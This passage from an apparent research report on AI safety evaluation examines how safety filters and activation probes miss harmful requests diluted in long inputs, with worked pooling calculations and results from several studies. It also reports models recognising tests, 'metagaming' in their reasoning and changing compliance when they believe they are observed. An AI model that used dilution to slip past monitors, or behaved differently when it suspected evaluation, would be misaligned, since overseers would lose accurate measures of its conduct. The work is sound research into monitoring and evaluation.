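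Translation causes a further problem, because a model asked to translate may instead refuse in the target language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, reports that a program searching for English refusal phrases accepted a refusal in Swahili as a translation.

### Measuring the pasted share

An annotation study could replace these proxies with an estimate. Annotators would mark the parts of each sampled prompt that look pasted and label the source of each part as an outside document, the chatbot's earlier reply, a copied jailbreak, an automated template or "unclear". The results should include both the share of prompts that contain pasted text and the share of all prompt text that is pasted, since a few long documents could make the second much larger than the first.

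The sample would have to include a larger share of long prompts than the log does. If the lognormal estimate is right, a random 2,000 prompts from the first WildChat release would contain only about 114 above 1,000 tokens. If half of those contained pasted material, the standard error of that share would be 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000 long prompts. The researchers would then weight each length group by its actual share of the log. They should also sample opening prompts separately from follow-ups, and flagged prompts separately from unflagged ones, because pasting may be more or less common in the prompts that matter most for safety.

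A study of pasting would need clear definitions. When O'Brien and colleagues first labelled WildChat conversations for users' misconceptions, agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then kept only categories with clear examples and used a language model to find candidates for people to check. A study of pasting could do the same, but it would also need a random sample of the prompts that the model rejected. Otherwise it would have the same gap as the SEAM search and could not estimate prevalence.

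Even annotators who agree can be wrong about what a stranger pasted. To measure their errors, the researchers could recruit participants as ThoughtTrace did, record every paste with their consent, and have the annotators label those messages without seeing the record. This would give the annotators' sensitivity, the share of prompts with pasted material that they identify, and their specificity, the share of fully typed prompts that they correctly leave unmarked. The corrected share is then

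true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, if annotators with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent find pasted material in 30 per cent of prompts, the corrected share is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 33 per cent. The correction assumes that the annotators make the same errors on the log as on the recorded messages, so the participants' tasks should include contracts, code and angry letters as well as everyday questions.

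## Do models and safety filters behave differently on long inputs?

Many safety filters become much less reliable as inputs get longer. A filter that catches most harmful texts of a few hundred words may miss most of those that are tens of thousands of words long. The effect of length varies more among models. When text is added, some newer models refuse harmful requests less often, others refuse more often, and a few barely change.

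A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks prompts or replies for harmful content. It can fail on an input that the model handles well, or catch one that the model mishandles, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

### Older models and long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 test cases, each with an instruction and web text. The text averages 5,424 words, about 500 times the length of a typical AdvBench request. Paid annotators searched for documents on subjects such as fraud or self-harm and wrote three instructions for each document. The researchers kept the instruction most likely to produce an unsafe reply. The tasks include summarising, rewriting and answering questions, so they are closer to what people do with pasted text than most benchmark items are.

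Three instances of GPT-4o mini graded the replies. One listed the risks in the instruction, one summarised the document, and one gave a verdict. The verdict was right in 92 per cent of the 500 cases checked.

Lu and colleagues also gave 16 models the instructions without the documents. Every model was safe less often with the documents than without them. The next table gives the percentage of safe results for five of the models.

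| Model | Instruction only | With document | Explainable by scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the document. Each model answered a long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and the case counted as safe only if both replies were safe. A short case needed only one safe reply. If documents had no effect and the two replies were independent, a safety rate of s would still fall to s², the figure in the last column. Two replies to nearly the same prompt usually agree, so the real effect of the scoring is probably smaller. It could still account for Mixtral's entire decline, but Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate on long cases is about 42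 points lower than the scoring could explain.

All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their safety rates are mainly of historical interest. Two smaller experiments in the same study are more useful today because they were designed to separate the effect of a document's content from the effect of its length.

Lu and colleagues gave four models 400 instructions with no added text, with random words, with a document on a different subject, or with the original document. The three kinds of added text were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document, but the kind of added text made little difference to the two Llama models. Its subject mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

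The second experiment varied the length of the text. The researchers took 200 long documents, had GPT-4o mini rate each paragraph's relevance, and built shorter versions from the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less safe with 500 words of relevant text than with none, but changed little as the text grew to 8,000 words and beyond. Many chat prompts contain at least 500 words. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of length, because the longer versions also contain a larger share of less relevant paragraphs.

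### Newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models on plainly stated AdvBench requests in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* The average safety rate was 100 per cent with no added text, 96 per cent with 16,000 added tokens and 95 per cent with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell further, from 100 to 72 and then to 55 per cent. The requests were the same at every length, so a change of topic cannot explain the decline.

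Agents respond less consistently to long inputs. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks that require several tool calls and added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated or related text. In the main runs, the added text was random tokens placed after the task. As inputs grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent, but the paper gives the final figure as about 10 per cent in one place and as half the starting rate in another. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens and more often as the input approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

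These comparisons isolate the effect of the added text well because the task never changed. However, random tokens are unlike anything people paste, and inputs this long are rare in ordinary chat, though coding agents often receive very long ones.

A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make the agents more dangerous. With 200,000 added tokens, Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it probably could not have completed the harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals.

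*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) provides more evidence for that suspicion in its results on questions based on a false premise, which a good answer would correct. Claude Haiku refused none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6 per cent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate reached 78.8 per cent at 512,000 tokens. A benchmark that counts every refusal as safe could therefore give a model a better score on long inputs just because it refuses more often.

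### How an activation probe combines token scores

An activation probe is a small safety filter that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes for each token, instead of the text. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. In its simplest form, it multiplies a token's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

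scoreⱼ = w · xⱼ + b

where xⱼ stands for the activations at token j, w for the weights and b for a constant. In the examples below, a positive score indicates harm. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has 2,000 scores but needs a single verdict, so the probe combines, or "pools", the scores and compares the result with a threshold.

The simplest method is to take the mean. Suppose that a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with a score of +5. Alone, it has a mean of +5. If the same 20 tokens appear among 1,980 harmless ones that each score −1, the mean is

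(20 × 5 − 1,980 × 1) / 2,000 = −0.94

The request has not changed, but the probe now classifies the prompt as harmless.

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because the highest score remains +5 however much harmless text surrounds it. But every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability of 0.0001 of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, then for n tokens

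chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The calculated false-alarm rate is 0.2 per cent for 20 tokens and 18 per cent for 2,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real increase would be slower. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more harmful prompts.

Other methods fall between these two. A softmax probe takes an average that gives high scores more weight:

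pooled score = Σ exp(scoreⱼ) × scoreⱼ / Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it learns the weights separately. A rolling-mean probe averages the scores within a short window, moves the window along the text and keeps the highest average. The next table compares four methods on the same 20 harmful tokens, assuming they are consecutive and all other tokens score −1.

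| Pooling method | 20 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +5 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| Softmax | +5 | +3.82 | −0.55 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Best window of 10 tokens | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Softmax works at 2,000 tokens but not at 100,000, where the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones even though each harmless token has a tiny weight. Averaging over a window preserves the harmful signal and is less sensitive than the maximum to a single odd token. For example, a window with one stray token at +5 and nine at −1 averages −0.4, which is below zero. But a window can miss harm that depends on words far apart.

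The best pooling method also depends on what the probe has to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, while the maximum and the rolling mean did worse on most of the test sets. The researchers think this is because the evidence that a conversation is high-stakes is often spread over the whole text. By contrast, a request for help with a cyberattack may take up only one line of a very long prompt.

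### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced this second problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They wanted probes that would detect requests for help with cyberattacks without flagging ordinary programming or legitimate security work.

They trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, both harmful and harmless. They chose the thresholds using only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. Harmful and harmless long prompts appeared only in the final test, along with two sets of adversarial prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

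The next table shows error rates as percentages. Most of the probes have several "heads", which are sets of learned weights that work in parallel. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The last three rows show Gemini models prompted to classify the text directly.

| Filter | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Overall test error |
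|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 6.18 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.01 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.73 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long data | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Highest token per head | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Highest token per head, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 38.14 |
| Best window | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 2.64 |
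| Best window in training, highest token in use | 0.5 | 1.85 | 8.12 | 1.73 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 3.71 |

The probes failed in both of the ways shown in the worked example. The mean probe missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. The probe that used the highest token value from each of 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. The threshold may have caused some of these false alarms, because the researchers chose it without using any long prompts.

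A benchmark of short prompts would barely show how much worse the attention probe is than the best-window probe on long attacks. The attention probe missed 10 per cent of short attacks, compared with 9 per cent for the best-window probe, and had fewer false alarms. On long attacks, it missed 88 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the best-window probe.

Adding long prompts to the training data solved most of the attention probe's problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not all fit in the accelerators' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. AlphaEvolve's design, trained without long prompts, had an overall error of 2.53 per cent, close to the 2.38 per cent for the attention probe trained with them.

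Those two figures are weighted averages, not shares of misclassified prompts. The paper's formula weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt at 50, a missed attack at 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question at 2. But the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2 and 3.9 per cent, so the two designs are close with either weight.

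The AlphaEvolve search may also have favoured designs that detect long attacks, because the measure it optimised apparently included such attacks while excluding jailbreaks and harmless long prompts. The best-window probe does not depend on that search, and Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the AlphaEvolve design.

The Gemini study does not isolate length. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories, so these prompts contained far more source code as well as far more tokens. The multi-turn results are even weaker evidence about form, because the training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks. Most of the probes missed more than a fifth of the multi-turn attacks in the test.

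### Dilution in filters that read text

Of the prompted Gemini models, Flash Lite had a miss rate five times as high on long attacks as on short ones, while Flash's was slightly lower on long attacks. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured the effect of length on 13 open text filters in 15 configurations, since two of the filters have both a strict and a loose setting.

The researchers took labelled texts from 17 safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, and surrounded them with neutral passages from Wikipedia to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the filters detected 76.0 per cent of the unsafe texts at the shortest length and 25.1 per cent at the longest. The next table gives the percentages for five of the filters.

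| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard detected nearly the same share of unsafe texts at 256 words, but at 4,096 words Qwen3Guard detected almost six times as many as WildGuard. Detection did not always fall as texts got longer. NemotronGuardV2's detection rate rose from 17 per cent at 4,096 words to 25 per cent at 32,768.

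In this test, a longer input also contains a smaller share of unsafe text. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set in which they repeated the unsafe text until it filled the whole input. Detection fell from 85.4 to 67.5 per cent, so length alone lowered it by about 18 points, compared with 51 points when the added text was harmless. Of these studies, this one separates length from dilution most clearly, although a text repeated dozens of times is not a natural prompt. Some of the 18-point drop may have occurred because inputs were longer than a filter could process.

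The share of unsafe text in an input predicted detection well. In prompts, the filters caught 73.7 per cent of unsafe texts that made up at least half of the words, but 31.7 per cent of those that made up less than 0.5 per cent. Pryce's message is shorter than any input in this test, and his threat to his landlord makes up about a sixth of it. If he had also pasted in a 5,000-word tenancy agreement, the threat would have made up less than 0.5 per cent of the words.

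Harmful requests are unlikely to appear inside Wikipedia articles, so the researchers repeated the test with 800 of the texts and other kinds of filler. With real conversations from WildChat, six filters detected an average of 68.7 per cent at 256 words, 44.0 per cent at 2,048 and 27.3 per cent at 32,768. With source code, detection fell from 83.7 to 49.0 per cent, and with Chinese text from 71.7 to 38.7 per cent. The type of filler therefore affects detection even at a fixed length, but detection declined as length increased with every type tested.

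A simple remedy is to split the input into pieces, check each one, and flag the whole input if any piece looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested this using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Splitting 32,768-word inputs into 256-word pieces raised the six filters' average F1 score from 40.2 to 78.1, but the method brought no improvement on inputs of 256 words.

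Splitting has the same weakness as taking the maximum. An input of 32,768 words has 128 such pieces. If each harmless piece had a 1 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, 72 per cent of harmless inputs of that length would cause at least one. The main test probably understates this problem, because the researchers removed every Wikipedia passage that at least one filter in a group marked as unsafe. Splitting can also separate a remark such as "i want him nervous" from the letter that gives it meaning.

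Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, varied length and the share of harmful text independently. They gave three small open models numbered lists of sentences, each 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and asked them to identify the harmful sentences by number. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the lists got longer. This is good evidence about length, but the task is harder than a filter's. A filter needs to detect only one harmful sentence, but the models had to find all of them, and a longer list with the same share of harmful text contains more.

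Given one sentence at a time, the models caught most of the harmful sentences but also flagged many harmless ones. Llama 3 caught 98 per cent of toxic comments in one set, but only 28 per cent of the comments it flagged were toxic. When the sentences were given in a list, the models estimated more accurately how much of the text was harmful, though they often picked the wrong sentences.

### Filters outside their training data

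A filter can also fail on new data without any change in length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a set of harmful prompts apart from Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. They report that the probes were over 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

The individual results vary more than that range suggests. Accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, but by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B trained on the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark recognised just 0.4 per cent of AdvBench items as harmful.

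The form of the prompts is a likely reason. AdvBench items are commands, as are most of Alpaca's harmless instructions. A probe that learned to associate questions with harm and commands with harmlessness would do very well on its training sets but very badly on AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes rely on a prompt's form by replacing its harmful content while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the harmless versions correctly. When the researchers reworded the harmless AdvBench and HarmBench versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

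When the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96 per cent of the time. The weakness was therefore in what the probes had learned, not in the models' ability to recognise harmful prompts.

These probes read only the activations at the last token, so dilution from averaging cannot explain their errors. But a filter could learn the same kind of shortcut from length. If all the harmful examples in its training data are short and many of the harmless ones are long, it may treat length as a sign that a prompt is safe.

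He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to make probes less dependent on single words, such as the name of a pathogen in a biology student's question. Their probe averages scores within windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. It also has a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless conversations. With the threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, it improved the detection rate by 35.55 per cent relative to earlier probes. (Neighbouring windows overlap, so one extreme token can still raise all eight.)

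The improvement was smaller on a more general set of high-stakes conversations. These averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the conversations on weapons. Length may not be the reason, though, because they also covered different subjects and had less precise labels. He and colleagues included harmless WildChat conversations in their test. Other developers could do the same and report false alarms separately for short and long prompts, which would reveal a filter that relies on length.

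## Can a model recognise a test from the form of its prompt?

Models can often tell a test from a real conversation when asked, partly by the form of the prompt. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. So a benchmark of one-sentence requests could give the wrong failure rate even for real one-sentence requests, if the model can tell test requests from real ones by their wording or layout.

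Suppose that a model gives harmful replies to 5 per cent of real requests of some kind. It recognises 90 per cent of the benchmark items that imitate them, and fails on only 1 per cent of the items it recognises. The benchmark would then show a failure rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

That is less than a third of the true rate.

### What GPT-5.2 recognised

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They collected the model's ChatGPT conversations and its attempts at several established tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record, including the replies, and judged whether it came from real use or a test. Another program searched the model's original reasoning for "metagaming", the researchers' term for thoughts about how someone might be checking or grading the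 model.

| Material | Classed as a test when asked | Metagaming in the original reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 16.91% |

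The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations fit this explanation. Many involved users who were informally testing the chatbot or wanted help with school assignments. (Replays of real conversations had almost the same rate as the originals, at 5.12 per cent.)

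AdvBench and HarmBench were not among the tests, so these rates do not show whether GPT-5.2 would recognise a one-sentence harmful request. The detector also had more than the prompt to judge from, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that a reply can strongly affect the verdict. They took opening prompts from real coding conversations with GPT-5.4 and asked several models whether each exchange was a test. The models answered "test" 72 per cent of the time when GPT-5.4's reply was attached, and 41 per cent of the time when each model had written its own reply to the same prompts.

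Other studies found recognition less reliable. They mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-5.2's yes-or-no verdicts would score about 0.97 on this measure. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the best result in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. The 12 models they tested themselves scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

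The lower scores partly reflect harder material. Li and colleagues' "real" conversations include 20 prompts that people wrote to attack a model, which are arguably tests too. The same problem would arise with LMSYS-Chat-1M, since most of its users were trying out the latest systems.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every AIME problem as a test, but its original reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.46 per cent of them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models. Probes on the models' activations could partly separate WildChat prompts from items in MASK, an honesty test, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs on MASK contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Recognising a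 test could still affect a model's behaviour, since a model need not mention everything that influences its answer.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models, with and without an added statement about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when told that the situation was real. Such statements can clearly change behaviour, but the results do not show that models are safer when they expect a test. Either statement may have made the request seem more serious.

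In a second experiment, the researchers altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing them towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "real use" lowered it by the same amount. If recognising a test has the same effect on this model without any intervention, HarmBench would make it look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

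Simple correlations between test awareness and behaviour are hard to interpret. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report that the reasoning model QwQ carried out instructions in 16.4 per cent of cases where its reasoning showed awareness of a test, and in 38.8 per cent of the others. They think the tasks in the second group were less harmful, which may explain the difference better than caution under observation.

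### Format and purpose

Tests often have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered answers, while most people write to a chatbot more freely. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from chat prompts may therefore learn only the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of prompts that varied format and purpose separately.

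The first set contained questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics. The second contained opening prompts from ShareGPT's ChatGPT conversations. For the third, a language model rewrote ShareGPT prompts as benchmark questions, mostly without changing their topics. The fourth contained opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues, as examples of tests that look like ordinary conversation.

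Prompt length could have been another shortcut, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original ShareGPT prompts only 113. Devbunova therefore selected ShareGPT prompts that matched the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two sets.

A standard probe was trained only on these two matched sets. A balanced probe was trained on all four sets, so layout no longer predicted the correct label. The table gives the percentage of each set that the probes classed as tests.

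| Prompts | Layout | Purpose | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Structured | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | Free | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT prompts | Free | Real use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShareGPT prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | Structured | Real use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the layout rather than the tone. When Devbunova had ShareGPT prompts rewritten in formal academic language without the benchmark layout, the probe classed almost none of them as tests. The 94.5 per cent may not be errors, though, since a person shown a question with four lettered answers would probably also guess that it came from a test.

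The balanced probe's success does not establish that it detects a prompt's purpose. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sets, and every free-form test came from MuTual, so the probe could have scored 100 per cent by detecting only MuTual's style of dialogue. A better check would use free-form tests from a source that was not in the probe's training data.

Nayan and colleagues used the same four sets but asked models directly. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Devbunova's experiment, had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts and 0.491 on these prompts, which is no better than guessing. The best of their models reached only 0.622. When asked, Llama did not successfully use whatever the balanced probe had found in its activations.

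### Are AdvBench and HarmBench recognisable as tests?

Both of Devbunova's probes classed every AdvBench item and every HarmBench text item as real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a different set of benchmarks and got a result that seems to contradict this: their probe flagged most of the safety prompts they tried as tests. Devbunova summarises their result as showing that safety benchmarks are consistently flagged.

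| | Devbunova | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| "Test" examples in training | Benchmark questions (plus MuTual for the balanced probe) | "Yes" answers to questions about whether the model is being tested |
| "Real use" examples in training | ShareGPT prompts (plus rewritten ones for the balanced probe) | "No" answers to the same questions |
| Activations used for the verdict | Last token | Average over all tokens |
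| Safety prompts | AdvBench and HarmBench | Four sets about deception |
| Share classed as tests | 0% | 37% to 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues' four sets look very different from AdvBench. The probe flagged all of the transcripts about a simulated stock trader who had used inside information. It also flagged 94 per cent of a set that asks the model to hide its abilities; the example from that set has lettered answers. It flagged 81 per cent of role-playing scenarios and 37 per cent of AI Liar, a set of situations in which lying is advantageous. The researchers suspect that AI Liar had the lowest rate because its items are concise and resemble real situations.

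Their study included Alpaca, a set of short instructions such as a request for a ten-line poem, as an example of real use. Of all the prompts in the study, these most resemble AdvBench items in form, because most AdvBench items are also short commands. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their summaries suggest.

The data Nguyen and colleagues used to set their probe's threshold may have favoured the same result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that simple counts of individual words separated the tests from the real requests in this set of 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test, while "write", which begins many AdvBench items, pointed to real use.

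Noël also found that probe results depend heavily on how researchers word the prompts that define a test. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared more aware of tests with 21 of 36 pairs of wordings and less aware with the other 15. A single probe's result on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence about what a model recognises, and Devbunova's zero may mean only that AdvBench does not look like an exam.

Newer models' answers to direct questions suggest that they can recognise short harmful requests as tests. Li and colleagues asked models about 20 items from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that draws partly on AdvBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classed 90 to 100 per cent of them as tests, depending on the question. GPT-5.4's answers varied much more, from 15 per cent when asked about the motive behind the exchange to 100 per cent when asked whether a subtle mistake would harm anyone.

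The sample is small, and the models read the replies as well as the requests. It is also unclear why the models identified the items as tests. They may have reacted to the subject, to blunt phrases like those Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench and HarmBench, or to sentences they remembered from training. A comparison with harmful prompts from a chat log would help. If models also label those prompts as tests, they are probably reacting to the subject and not to anything particular to benchmarks.

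### Is a short prompt a giveaway?

Prompt length alone seems to be a weak clue. On the 400 prompts that Noël examined, Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.584 for a classifier based only on length and 0.816 for their probe. Noël reports 0.595 for length alone and 0.993 for words.

If models did use length in such data, a short prompt might look more like real use. Before Devbunova matched the lengths, the benchmark questions were more than twice as long as the ShareGPT prompts. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe confidently classified as real use tended to be slightly shorter. Short messages are normal in chat, so the length of an AdvBench item is little indication that it is a test.

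Longer tests are not necessarily harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 identified every SWE-Bench task and every item in a test about checking long documents, and Needham and colleagues found that recognition was best on agent transcripts, which are often long. Extra text can contain more clues, so adding a cover story or a pasted document to an AdvBench item would not reliably disguise it.

The narrow range of lengths in AdvBench is obvious from the whole file but can't be detected from a single item, which is all a model receives at a time. Each item gives the model a serious request with no reason, background or earlier conversation, and that may well look artificial. The clue would be the missing context rather than the length, since a short request can have context if it follows several earlier turns.

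None of these experiments isolates the effect of length. Devbunova's matching rules out length as an explanation for one result, but it does not show what would happen if the length changed. A direct test could write the same harmful request at about 15, 60 and 500 tokens, with the same layout and equally blunt wording, and compare these versions with flagged chat-log prompts of similar length and subject. Models would judge whether each prompt was a test without seeing any reply to it, and separate runs would record whether they complied. The longer versions would need two forms, one with relevant background and one with neutral filler, to separate the effect of length from that of context.

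## How much of real use does a set of short items cover?

A set of short, self-contained requests covers perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the replies in WildChat's first release. About 39 per cent of those replies are to the opening message of a conversation. Under the lognormal model, about a quarter of all prompts have 8 to 33 tokens, the range of AdvBench items, and 63 per cent have fewer than 100. If opening prompts are about as long as other prompts, about 10 per cent of replies are to opening prompts in AdvBench's range, and about 25 per cent are to opening prompts under 100 tokens.

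A stratum is a class of prompts that share a form, such as opening prompts under 100 tokens. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum over the strata:

R = Σ wₛ rₛ

where wₛ is the share of use in stratum s and rₛ is the failure rate there. Coverage is the total of wₛ over the strata with enough items to estimate rₛ. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the same correction for benchmarks of general ability, which often give every subject equal weight. In its simplest case, users experience twice the average error that an equally weighted benchmark shows.

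If a benchmark has no items in a stratum, the failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### What a clean score proves

Suppose that a model gives no harmful replies to 520 independent opening requests, the number in AdvBench. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which a clean score would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.57%

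A common shortcut, 3/n, gives an upper bound of 0.58 per cent on the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses the bound as about one failure in 174 prompts.

To keep the example simple, let the 520 items represent all opening prompts, or 39 per cent of use. With no assumption about later turns, the bound on the whole is

0.39 × 0.57% + 0.61 × 100% = 61%

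Almost all of the 61.2 per cent bound comes from the untested turns. Another million clean opening items would lower it only to 61.0 per cent.

A useful bound requires an assumption about how the failure rates of opening and later turns are related. If later turns fail at most k times as often as opening ones, the bound becomes 0.57% × (0.39 + 0.61k). The next table gives the results for WildChat's first release and for ShareChat, where only 22 per cent of replies answer an opening message.

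| Later turns fail at most | WildChat, first release | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|
| as often as opening turns | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| twice as often | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 10 times as often | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 100 times as often | 35% | 45% |
| no limit | 61% | 78% |

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) applies similar reasoning to clinical trials. It uses one number to limit how far outcomes in a new population may differ from those in the trial. The range of possible treatment effects in the new population widens as that limit loosens.

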